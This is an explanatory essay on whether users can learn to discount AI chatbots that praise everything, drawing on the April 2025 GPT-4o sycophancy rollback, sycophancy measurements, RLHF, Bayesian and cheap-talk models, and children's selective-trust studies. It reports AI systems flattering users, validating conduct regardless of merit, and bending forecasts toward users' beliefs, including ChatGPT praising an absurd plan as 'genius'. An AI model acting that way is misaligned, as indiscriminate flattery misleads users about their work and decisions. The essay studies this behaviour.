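# Can users learn to discount an AI that praises everything?

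## What an AI that praises everything does, and what discounting it would mean

In AI research, sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user whether or not this is warranted. Chatbots are often sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When an AI praises weak work about as readily as strong work, its praise carries almost no information about the work. A user who knew this could discount the praise, much as a journal editor discounts the recommendations of a referee who recommends every paper. The evidence on whether users learn to do this comes from psychology and economics as well as computer science.

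In April 2025 a user showed OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a gag gift. In a reply reprinted by Willison (2025), ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius" and praised the user for thinking through production, safety, marketing and positioning. According to the user, ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000 in the venture.

Someone whose plan gets such a reply can't conclude much from it alone. The same words would be excellent news from an adviser who uses them for one plan in fifty, but if the chatbot produces them for nearly every plan, the reader learns almost nothing from them. Selective praise is informative about quality because it goes mostly to good work, while indiscriminate praise goes to good and bad work at about the same rate. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described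 the ChatGPT of that week as offering uncritical praise for virtually any idea, which would put it close to the indiscriminate extreme.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The reply came from a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday the 27th, its staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt (the instructions OpenAI places before every conversation), and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

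OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions.

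The episode is also weak, mixed evidence about users. People in the trial liked the model, whatever they noticed about it. Yet within days of the general release, other users were posting screenshots to complain or laugh. These users chose to post, often about ideas they knew were absurd, and it is easier to notice a chatbot praising a joke than to doubt its praise for one's own serious work.

Restoring the old version did not make ChatGPT's praise reliable. Later that year, Tangermann's *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You’re Quitting Your Job* described a user who proposed leaving a job to start a business matching spare lids with jars, which ChatGPT urged the user not to do. In the magazine's own trials, ChatGPT raised practical objections to a scheme for posting coins to a central pool but enthusiastically praised a service for peeling other people's oranges. Someone who had seen only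 the objections could reasonably have thought it was good at telling good ideas from bad ones. OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026. It had withdrawn the model once before, then brought it back when some paying subscribers asked for more time with it.

### Agreement, praise and validation

Sycophancy covers at least three behaviours that a user might need to discount. An AI can agree with a false claim, such as a user's statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It can praise a piece of work, such as a business plan. It can also validate conduct by assuring users that they acted well. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested validation with pairs of accounts of the same conflict, one from the wronged party and one rewritten from the perspective of the person at fault. In 48% of cases, the models cleared whichever party was asking.

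Researchers have studied these behaviours very unevenly. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by whether the AI's response concerns the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. Open agreement with errors about checkable facts appeared in 44 of the papers, and open praise of a user's abilities, character or work in only 12. Yet the 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed did see unwarranted praise as sycophantic. They gave it an average of 1.74 on a scale from −3 to +3, where higher means more sycophantic, compared with 0.21 for deference that shows only in tone. Results about agreement may not carry over to praise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats the two as separate behaviours, and Ye and colleagues note that researchers can turn one up or down inside a model independently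 of the other.

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct measurement of how closely AI praise follows quality. The researchers gave models contributions of known quality, including right and wrong answers to sums, better and worse moral reasoning, and profound-sounding nonsense. They also varied who the user appeared to be, because "great job" suits a five-year-old who adds correctly but sounds odd to an engineer. A language model scored the praise in each sentence of the replies. The researchers then used a formula fitted to their judgments to estimate how much praise each exchange deserved, and counted anything above that as excess.

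For GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, deserved praise rose nearly 200-fold between the least and the most deserving tenth of exchanges, from 0.04 to 8.12. The praise the model gave rose only about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87. Praise therefore rises and falls with quality to some degree (covariation), and "praises everything alike" is a slight exaggeration. The narrow range of actual praise is a more reliable finding than the 200-fold figure, which depends heavily on a fitted formula that mixes the quality of the work with what one would expect of the person. The problem also varies by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, praised excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of replies about chemistry. Adding "What do you think?" to a contribution raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2%, and authors who want a verdict will probably add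 something similar.

Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, postdoctoral researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, make a different distinction, between numerical and verbal sycophancy, which LaMontagne explains in *AI Sycophancy*. In numerical sycophancy, the AI moves its answer away from the facts and closer to what the user believes. In verbal sycophancy, it flatters the user, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a founder expects 10,000 customers in the first year when the evidence supports 2,000. A numerically sycophantic chatbot might forecast 6,000, while a verbally sycophantic one might forecast 2,000 and add compliments. The founder can ignore the compliments and lose nothing, but correcting the forecast of 6,000 is much harder because the founder does not know what the figure would otherwise have been.

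Raux and Zuo's project with Sinan Aral, the initiative's director, is unfinished. The researchers first measure both numerical and verbal sycophancy in leading models. They then randomly assign people to AI tools with different levels of each kind and record how far their opinions shift, and finally they examine whether people's decisions get better or worse. They also ask participants how confident they were at the start and how much sycophancy they recognise. Comparing how much sycophancy participants recognise with how far their opinions shift should help to show whether people who recognise flattery also resist it.

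### Why training on human ratings rewards agreement

Developers shape how a chatbot replies partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot towards replies that this preference model scores highly. If the raters even slightly favour replies that agree with the user, the preference model learns that bias and training can magnify it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found such a bias by describing 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features and testing which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature shifted the probability of a reply being preferred by more than about six percentage points,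 and people also favoured truthful replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) later described the mechanism mathematically. To a first approximation, training increases sycophancy when, among the replies the model would already produce, those endorsing the user's belief earn a higher average reward than the rest.

Sharma and colleagues also asked five assistants of the time to comment on solutions to maths problems, arguments and poems. They then asked again about the same texts, adding a sentence that said the user really liked the text, had written it, really disliked it, or had not written it. The comments tended to be warmer when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and colder when the user claimed to dislike it. Such feedback partly reflects the user's own opinion, so someone who opens with "here is my plan, I'm really excited about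 it" has already shaped much of the feedback they will get.

Human ratings are probably not the only cause, although 88.7% of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues agreed that preference training is the primary one. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 lines of openly available models through 741 saved stages of training. Most of the models already gave way to users before post-training, the later phase that includes learning from preferences. Post-training then raised the average level of this behavior in some models and lowered it in others. They measured how readily a model abandons or adopts a verdict, but did not measure praise, which may develop differently.

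### Discounting, distrust and disuse

Discounting means giving a source's praise or agreement less weight because of what one knows about the source. If a chatbot calls a user's business plan "genius", the user discounts the praise if they think no better of the plan than before because they know the chatbot calls most plans genius. The standard for discounting is calibration, the match between the weight a person gives a source and how informative the source is. Someone who ignores praise that does depend on quality is discounting too much.

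A user who distrusts AI in general discounts everything it produces, including the arithmetic and the summary of tax rules as well as the compliment. Giving up the AI goes further still, and can deprive the user of useful information even when the AI is sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, although the vast majority of experts in an accompanying survey had predicted the opposite. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, but the information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery. The business author could sensibly keep using the chatbot for its list of likely costs and ignore its enthusiasm.

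A user can have a low opinion of an AI without discounting its praise. Perception is how a user rates the AI (its trustworthiness, objectivity or quality), and influence is how far the AI changes what the user believes or intends. A user might notice the flattery, rate the chatbot poorly for it, and still end up with a higher opinion of the plan it praised.

### What a user would have to learn

To learn to discount the praise through experience, without being warned, a user must do five things: notice that the praise does not vary with the work, obtain ground truth (knowledge of how good the work is, independent of the praise), infer what kind of source the AI is, apply that to their own case, and judge the work differently. A user can fail at any one of these and still succeed at the others.

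Users will find it hard to notice that an AI praises everything. Sharma and colleagues could see the bias because they gave an assistant the same passages under several descriptions. An ordinary user gets one reply to one draft, and Cheng and colleagues point out in *ELEPHANT* that a single query gives little basis for judging whether a model affirms too much. Crude flattery is easier to notice. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom VentureBeat quoted during the GPT-4o affair, attributed the uproar to that model being very bad at sycophancy, and expected more skilful versions to be harder to detect.

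How soon users can tell whether praise was deserved depends on the subject. A wrong sum shows up at once, a business plan may take a year to fail, and a person who asks whether they treated a friend fairly may never find out. Praise was least trustworthy where users are least able to check it. When Vennemeyer and colleagues judged GPT-5.4's replies by hand, they found excessive praise in 49.6% of those on moral reasoning and in under 3% of those on mathematics, chemistry or economics.

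Even if a user compiles a track record by comparing the source's past judgments with the ground truth, they still have to interpret it. A founder whose plan failed after a chatbot praised it can blame the market or a partner and keep trusting the chatbot. The source may also change. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance, so a user who had spent months learning how far to trust its judgments was suddenly using a model that behaved differently under the same name.

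Applying the lesson to oneself is a separate difficulty. An author can believe that chatbots flatter people and still think the compliment on their own chapter is deserved. It may be, since an AI that praises everything also praises good chapters, but the compliment is no reason to think this chapter is good. Even someone who accepts this may fail to revise their estimate of their work, and may put the $30,000 into the plan despite telling friends that the chatbot praises everybody.

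## How much praise from an indiscriminate praiser should count

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, determines how much a compliment should raise an author's opinion of a draft. To apply it, the author needs to know how likely the draft was to be good before the review, how often the reviewer praises good drafts, and how often the reviewer praises weak ones. Authors rarely know the last of these, which is much of the reason praise is hard to discount.

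### The likelihood ratio

The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a draft is good divided by the probability that it is weak. If 30% of an author's drafts are good, the odds for any one of them are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. After praise,

new odds = old odds × (praise rate for good drafts ÷ praise rate for weak drafts)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. To derive the formula, write Bayes' rule once for "good" and once for "weak":

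P(good | praise) = P(praise | good) × P(good) ÷ P(praise)

P(weak | praise) = P(praise | weak) × P(weak) ÷ P(praise)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(praise), the reviewer's overall rate of praise, so generosity does not matter in itself. Praise from someone who praises every good draft and half the weak ones should count exactly as much as praise from someone who praises 2% of good drafts and 1% of weak ones, because both are twice as likely to praise a good draft as a weak one.

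In this example, which uses invented rates, two reviewers each read 1,000 drafts, of which 300 are good. The selective reviewer praises 90% of good drafts and 20% of weak ones, a ratio of 4.5. The sycophant praises 98% of good drafts and 93% of weak ones, a ratio of about 1.05.

| Reviewer | Good drafts praised (of 300) | Weak drafts praised (of 700) | Chance that a praised draft is good | Chance that an unpraised draft is good |
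|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 270 | 140 | 66% | 5% |
| Sycophant | 294 | 651 | 31% | 11% |

Praise from the selective reviewer should raise the author's belief from 30% to 66%, but praise from the sycophant should raise it only to 31%. An author who mistakes the sycophant for the selective reviewer will overrate a praised draft by 35 percentage points, even if their arithmetic is correct. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which a user states a hypothesis and a chatbot picks examples to fit it. A user who takes those examples for a fair sample can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still misjudge the hypothesis.

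Readers should discount the sycophant's praise steeply but not entirely. Each independent compliment multiplies the odds that the draft is good, and about 29 from the sycophant would equal one from the selective reviewer. Asking the same chatbot about the same draft 29 times would not produce independent compliments, since whatever led it to praise the draft the first time will probably do so again.

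The absence of praise from the sycophant is much more informative than its praise. It withholds praise from 2% of good drafts and 7% of weak ones, so an author who gets no compliment should lower their estimate that the draft is good from 30% to about 11%. Someone who had learned to ignore everything the chatbot said about quality would miss this warning, though it comes for only 55 drafts in 1,000. Averaged over praise and its absence, the selective reviewer's verdict moves the author's belief by 29 percentage points and the sycophant's by 2. These averages are proportional to a simple measure of covariation, the gap between each reviewer's praise rates for good and weak drafts. The gap is 70 points for the selective reviewer and 5 for the sycophant.

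Real replies also vary in warmth. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's praise rises somewhat with quality, so its users could learn something from how strongly it praises them. The formula can account for this if the author uses the rates for the particular words. Suppose a chatbot calls 10% of good drafts and 2% of weak ones "genius" and calls everything else "nice work". "Genius" then has a ratio of 5, while "nice work" should slightly lower the author's belief that the draft is good, from 30% to 28%. This only works if the chatbot keeps its strongest words for good work, which ChatGPT failed to do in April 2025 when it used "genius" for excrement on a stick.

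*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats Bayes' rule as the ideal for how far a language model should defer to its user. It notes that in ordinary conversation, neither the starting confidence nor the source's informativeness is usually known. An author has the same problem when deciding how much a chatbot's compliment should count.

### Learning how often a reviewer praises weak work

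One remedy is to track how often the source turns out to be right. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this an outcome-based strategy and give the example of a pregnancy test. Anyone who compares enough test results with what later happened can work out how often the test is wrong.

The same method works for a reviewer. Let *w* be the rate at which the reviewer praises weak drafts, and suppose the author starts by treating every value of *w* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the reviewer's verdicts are independent, the chance that it praises *n* weak drafts in a row is *w*ⁿ. After seeing this happen, the author should weight each possible value of *w* by *w*ⁿ, and the expected rate becomes

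∫ *w* × *w*ⁿ d*w* ÷ ∫ *w*ⁿ d*w* = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The estimate is 1/2 before any evidence, 2/3 after one praised weak draft, 4/5 after three and 9/10 after eight. A separate calculation of the same form, using only good drafts, gives the praise rate for good work.

A sycophantic chatbot can therefore gain credibility with authors who show it only work that they already know is good. Suppose it has praised ten such drafts. The author's estimate of its praise rate for good work is now 11/12, but the estimate for weak work is still 1/2, because the author has shown it no weak work. The likelihood ratio appears to be about 1.8, so a compliment on a new draft with a 30% chance of being good would raise the author's belief that the draft is good to 44%. Before the ten good drafts, the same compliment would not have changed that belief. If the chatbot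 also praises one weak draft, the 44% falls to 37%, and if it praises three, it falls to 33%.

An author may start with a more definite suspicion, such as that the reviewer is either the selective one or the sycophant described above. Each praised weak draft then multiplies the odds on "sycophant" by 93/20, or 4.65, while each praised good draft multiplies them by only 98/90, or 1.09. One praised weak draft is therefore as much evidence as 18 praised good ones, and three praised weak drafts take an author from even odds to about 100 to 1. In principle, then, users could learn quickly by submitting three pieces of work with serious faults and checking whether the reviewer praises them.

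The author does have to be right that the test drafts are weak. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that an outcome-based strategy treats the final outcomes as certain, and that one can always ask what justifies this certainty. That question is mostly philosophical for a pregnancy test, but it matters in practice for poems. If a chatbot praises a poem that the author thinks is bad, either the chatbot is flattering the author or the author has misjudged the poem.

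The results also apply only to the kind of work tested, since rates of excessive praise differ so much between subjects. And few people would choose to learn a tool's error rate from their own mistakes. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn note in *Formal models of source reliability* (2020) that users of medical tests do not expect to discover a test's reliability for themselves, because it must be extensively checked before it reaches the market. Chatbot users could likewise rely on published measurements of AI praise if these covered their kind of work and the current version of the model.

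### When praise alone cannot settle the matter

Most authors can remember being praised but have no independent record of how good the work was. Take a strong writer, 96% of whose drafts are good, with a discerning reviewer who praises 98% of good drafts and 20% of weak ones. This writer hears praise for

0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 94.9% of drafts.

The author from the earlier example, with 30% good drafts and the sycophant, hears praise for

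0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.93 = 94.5% of drafts.

A few hundred replies would not be enough to tell these two authors apart. If the strong writer's share of good drafts were 95.5% instead of 96%, the two praise rates would match exactly, and no number of replies would be enough. Yet a praised draft has a 99% chance of being good if it comes from the strong writer and a 31% chance if it comes from the other author.

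Statisticians call this an identification problem: different states of the world produce the same data. If *q* is the share of drafts that are good, and *g* and *w* are the praise rates for good and weak ones, then

overall praise rate = *q* × *g* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

The author observes only the left-hand side, and there are three unknowns on the right.

In that situation, the author's conclusion depends heavily on their opinion of themselves. Imagine three people who each believe that they are either the strong writer (96% good drafts) or the weaker one (30%), and that their reviewer is either the discerning one or the sycophant. All three consider the two kinds of reviewer equally likely, and they differ only in how likely they think they are to be the strong writer. Each submits 20 drafts and hears praise for 19.

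| Belief in being the strong writer, before | Belief in being the strong writer, after | Belief that the reviewer is a sycophant, after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 83% |
| 50% | 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 88% | 50% |

The 19 compliments rule out one combination, a weaker writer with a discerning reviewer, who would have praised only about 43% of the drafts. The other combinations all remain plausible. The modest author therefore becomes fairly sure that the reviewer is a flatterer, while the confident author is no more suspicious than at the start. All three authors have reasoned correctly, and all three now think better of their own writing, even the modest one.

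Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, say that a learner faces two questions at once, "did I do well?" and "is this person informative?" They also cite earlier research in which children tended to think they had done well when they had not. If adult authors share that optimism, many of them will fit the bottom row of the table.

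An author can escape the problem by learning what share of their drafts are good, even without knowing which ones. Suppose the weaker writer, 94.5% of whose drafts get praise, learns from an outside source, such as a run of anonymous competitions, that about 30% of them are good. Even if the reviewer praised every good draft, those would account for only 30 of the 94.5 percentage points. The other 64.5 must come from the 70% of drafts that are weak, so the reviewer praises at least 92% of weak drafts.

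The same reasoning works across users. If a chatbot praises 95% of what people send it, talent cannot explain the praise unless nearly all of that work is good. Individual users do not see the replies other people get, which may be part of why the screenshots of April 2025 had such an effect.

### Judging the reviewer and the draft together

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002) model someone who must judge a claim and its source at the same time. They wrote about scientific instruments, but the model applies equally to testimony. In this model, a source is either fully reliable, giving a positive report exactly when the claim is true, or a randomiser, giving a positive report at some rate *a* whether or not the claim is true. An indiscriminate praiser is a randomiser with *a* close to 1.

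Let *h* be the author's initial probability that the draft is good and *r* the probability that the reviewer is reliable. Praise can come about in two ways. The reviewer may be reliable and the draft good, with probability *hr*, or the reviewer may be a randomiser who happened to praise it, with probability *a*(1 − *r*). After a compliment, therefore,

P(reliable | praise) = *hr* ÷ [*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)]

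P(good | praise) = *h*[*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)] ÷ [*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)]

The first expression is larger than *r* only when *h* is larger than *a*, so a compliment should increase an author's trust in the reviewer only if the draft was more likely to be good than an unreliable reviewer was to praise it.

The effect of a compliment on a user's trust in an AI therefore depends on how the user imagines an unreliable one. For example, a user might think their draft has a 60% chance of being good and the chatbot has a 50% chance of being reliable. If they think an unreliable chatbot makes random errors and praises half of what it sees, a compliment raises their trust in the chatbot from 50% to 55%. If they think an unreliable chatbot praises 95% of what it sees, the same compliment lowers their trust to 39%. A general warning that AI makes mistakes could leave users expecting random errors, when expecting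 near-constant praise would protect them from flattery.

A single criticism has the opposite effect, raising trust from 50% to 89% for the author who expects flattery from a bad chatbot. The 89% is too high for real chatbots, because the model leaves out sources that distinguish good from bad a little but flatter a lot, as ChatGPT did with the jar lids and the oranges.

In these models, agreement between independent sources also counts as evidence. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of a book by Bovens and Hartmann, analyses how an implausible report can end up more credible than a plausible one when several independent witnesses give it. Agreement is strong evidence when unreliable witnesses would have been unlikely to give the same report by chance. Shared praise is weaker evidence because praise is what unreliable reviewers are most likely to give. Compliments from three independent sycophants,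 each with a ratio of 1.05, would raise the 30% draft to 33%, while compliments from three selective reviewers would raise it to 97%.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, and then Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test how well joint inference works without a track record. Their artificial agents received ten reports about a single claim from a source of unknown quality, and after each report revised both their belief in the claim and their trust in the source. Some agents used Bovens and Hartmann's model, and others used one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source can fall anywhere between perfect accuracy and systematic lying. For comparison, another agent kept its trust at 0.66 throughout.

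When the agents started with no information about the claim, those that kept revising their trust in the source ended up only about as accurate as the one that never did. They could judge the source by little except whether its reports were consistent with one another, and a source can be consistently wrong. Telling the agents how often claims of this kind were true helped them estimate the source's reliability, but improved the accuracy of their beliefs less. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem when there are no relevant past outcomes to check. The simulations concern repeated reports about one claim rather than praise for many different drafts, but a writer trying to interpret an AI's praise faces much the same difficulty.

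Part of the problem is double counting. A correct Bayesian would remember every past report and recalculate from its original beliefs whenever a new one arrived. The simulated agents kept only their latest opinions of the claim and the source, and treated the two as unrelated. But a favourable report links them. The claim now looks better partly because the source might be reliable, and the source looks better partly because the claim might be true. An agent that ignores this link gives later reports the wrong weight, and its final belief can depend on the order in which they arrived. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies joint inference in long conversations with a sycophantic bot.

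### Reasoning from the reviewer's motives

An author with no track record to go on can still ask what the reviewer gains by praising. Economists study this question as part of cheap talk, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send. The founding paper, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), considers a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. When their interests differ, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls into. The closer their interests, the more informative the messages can be.

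*Lecture 4*, from Wolitzky's (2024) MIT lecture notes, includes a version that fits reviewing well. Applied to reviewing, it assumes that the quality of drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reviewer wants the author to act as though a draft were better than it is by some amount *b*. If the reviewer can send only praise or criticism, it must be indifferent between them at the dividing line, which puts the line at 1/2 − 2*b*. With a bias of 0.1, the reviewer criticises the bottom 30% of drafts and praises the rest. With a bias of 0.2, it criticises only the bottom 10%. At 0.25 the line reaches zero, so the reviewer praises everything and the author has no reason to listen.

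Game theorists call that last outcome a babbling equilibrium. Wolitzky explains that one always exists in cheap talk, because if the receiver ignores the messages, the sender has no reason to make them informative. When the receiver faces a yes-or-no choice and the sender always wants a yes, babbling is the only outcome. A chatbot trained on users' approval is roughly in that sender's position, although it need not be calculating anything.

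In a babbling equilibrium, the receiver understands the sender's policy and correctly gives the messages no weight. A user who learned successfully would end up in this position, but the theory assumes the understanding from the start, so it cannot explain how a user would acquire it.

Comparisons can be more credible than praise. Wolitzky gives an example from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller wants to sell only one of two goods and does not care which. The buyer can't believe the seller's claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by lying about that. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer benefits too. An author might likewise learn more by asking a chatbot which of two drafts is stronger than by asking whether either is good. The result is fragile, since even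 a slight preference for one good could determine what the seller says. A chatbot that has been told which draft the author prefers may favor that draft.

Agreement raises a slightly different problem, because a reviewer who wants to please has to find out what the listener already thinks. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed why workers conform to their supervisors' opinions when firms rely on subjective evaluations. *Why Yes Men*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism. A boss has a rough estimate of some number and wants an employee to work out a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This encourages careful work, since a careful estimate and the boss's estimate both tend to be near the truth, but it also encourages the employee to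 find out what the boss thinks and repeat it. Human raters who cannot check a chatbot's answer are in a similar position to the boss.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both hard work and honest reports, so yes men are not inevitable. Hanson objects that a boss in Prendergast's position ought to hide their opinion until the employee has reported, yet real bosses with yes men usually make their views clear. The post suggests that these bosses may be displaying dominance, or may need to appear right to their own bosses. Chatbot users also volunteer their opinions, and Sharma and colleagues found that an assistant's feedback shifts when users do.

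A listener can in principle undo the distortion. The founder in the earlier example expects 10,000 customers and hears a forecast of 6,000. If the founder knows that the chatbot gives the user's view and its own evidence equal weight, the evidence must point to 2,000. If the chatbot gives the user's view a weight of only one quarter, the evidence points to about 4,700. The founder cannot tell from the forecast which weight is right, but can avoid having to guess by asking for the forecast before mentioning the 10,000.

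## How children work out whose praise is informative

Four-year-olds can already do a simple version of what an author needs to do with a chatbot's compliments. After watching two teachers comment on a handful of tracings, they rely more on the teacher who praises only the good tracings. Psychologists call this selective trust. Most of the research concerns whom children believe about the names of things, and the work on praise grew out of it.

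### Counting a speaker's mistakes

In the usual experiment, a child first watches two adults name familiar objects. One names them correctly, while the other gets them wrong, for example by calling a spoon a duck. The adults then give different made-up names to an object the child has never seen, and the child decides whom to believe. In one such experiment, *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) found that four-year-olds sided with the adult who had been right before, but three-year-olds did not. The three-year-olds did prefer a knowledgeable speaker to one who admitted not knowing the names, perhaps because they find ignorance easier to understand than error.

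In that first comparison, one adult was always right and the other always wrong. Someone who praises everything has a mixed record, right about the good work and wrong about the weak work. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) tested mixed records in two experiments with 98 children aged three and four. Two women each named four familiar objects on film, and the researchers varied how many each got right. The researchers also made the women easier to tell apart by keeping them in the same places and repeating what each had said, according to *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009). The table gives the share of new names for which children believed the more accurate woman. Guessing would give 50%.

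| Accuracy of the two speakers | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0%, first experiment | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0%, second experiment | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

The three-year-olds favoured the better speaker only when she had made no mistakes. Once both women had made a mistake, the children did no better than guessing, even if one woman had been right three times and the other never. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds trust everyone until a first mistake and then stop. This rule would protect a child from a flatterer, who would lose the child's trust after one compliment for an obviously bad drawing, but it would also make the child stop trusting an honest teacher after one mistake.

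Four-year-olds still trusted a woman who had made a mistake if the other woman had made more, but they did so less reliably when the gap was small. When one woman had given three right answers and the other had given one, the children believed the more accurate woman 62% of the time. When the experimenter asked beforehand which woman they wanted to consult, they chose her only 53% of the time.

It is unclear whether four-year-olds count mistakes or track the proportion of answers that are wrong. Pasquini and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing a speaker who is wrong four times out of eight with one who is wrong four times out of four. A child who counts mistakes should have no preference between them, while a child who tracks proportions should prefer the first. The distinction would matter with a chatbot that gives hundreds of verdicts, because a simple count of mistakes will soon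 make it look worse than a friend who has read only two drafts.

Children could favour an accurate speaker without understanding why another speaker was wrong. Eighteen children failed every question on a test of whether they knew that people can hold false beliefs, yet as a group they still favoured a speaker who had always been right. Users might likewise be able to discount an AI's praise without knowing how its training produced it. What children learn about a speaker also seems to last. Pasquini and colleagues mention unpublished work in which three- and four-year-olds still favoured the accurate speaker a week after seeing four objects named.

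A speaker's poor record can also outweigh a confident manner. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers who had seen no track record sided with the more confident of two speakers on 58.8% of trials. Children who had seen the confident speaker make mistakes about familiar animals sided with that speaker on about 40%.

### The six tracings

Asaba and colleagues applied the same approach to praise. They used tracing because preschoolers know the activity and can see whether a line follows the shape. In two videos, a boy called Johnny shows a teacher six tracings, three good and three bad, and tells her he really wants to know which ones are good. The selective teacher says "Wow, that's great!" about each good tracing and puts a star sticker on it. She says "Hm, this one's okay!" about each bad one. The overpraising teacher calls all six great and puts a sticker on every one.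 Both teachers sound friendly throughout.

Eighty children aged four and five took part in the first experiment. Before the videos, each child made two tracings, which the experimenter put away in separate envelopes. For half the children, the experimenter later took the envelopes out of the room, then returned and said that one teacher had called the first tracing great and the other teacher had called the second one great. The compliments differed only in who had given them. Each child then chose the best tracing to show their own teacher, without opening the envelopes. Of these 40 children, 72.5% chose the tracing that the selective teacher had praised.

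The other 40 children watched the same videos but were asked which teacher was trying to be nice, and 82.5% chose the overpraiser. In an online version, 86 adults chose one of another child's hidden tracings for a contest. Most (87.2%) chose the one that the selective teacher had praised, and 93.0% thought the overpraiser was trying to be nice.

These figures include lucky guesses. If everyone who missed the difference between the teachers chose at random, the children's 72.5% correct means that about 45% of them understood it, and the adults' 87.2% means that about 74% did. About a quarter of the adults would then have failed to use a pattern they had just seen in six clear examples. The researchers had already excluded 14 adults who could not remember how many tracings each teacher had praised.

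The answers about niceness suggest that children could regard the overpraiser as kind and still rely less on her compliments, and so that a source can be well liked without having much influence. The evidence is indirect because one group of children chose a tracing and another answered the niceness question. When the researchers also asked the first group about niceness, after the children had made their choice, 55% named the selective teacher, close to an even split. Asaba and colleagues suspect that choosing a tracing had affected the answers. Only the adults clearly regarded the overpraiser as kind while relying less on her compliments.

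The selective teacher praised three tracings and the overpraiser six, so people may have favored the selective teacher's praise only because it was rarer. To test this, Asaba and colleagues replaced the overpraiser with a teacher who called the three bad tracings great and the three good ones okay. Both teachers now praised equally often, so rarity could not explain a preference for either one's praise. Still, 90.1% of 91 adults and 75% of 24 four-year-olds chose the tracing that the selective teacher had praised. Most of the adults (72.5%) thought the teacher who praised the bad tracings was the one trying to be nice.

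Asaba and colleagues conclude that children track how praise varies with quality. But the children could also have succeeded by counting mistakes, as in the naming experiments. The selective teacher made none, the overpraiser made three, and the teacher with reversed judgements made six. Even the three-year-olds' rule of trusting only people with a perfect record would have given the right answer in both experiments.

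The two methods give different answers when most of the work is good. Suppose one teacher sees five good tracings and one bad one, and praises all six. Another sees three good and three bad, and praises all the good ones and one of the bad ones. Each has made one mistake in six. But the first teacher's praise is no guide to quality, because it went to good and bad tracings alike, while the second teacher is three times as likely to praise a good tracing as a bad one, a likelihood ratio of 3.

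### Nice people and good news

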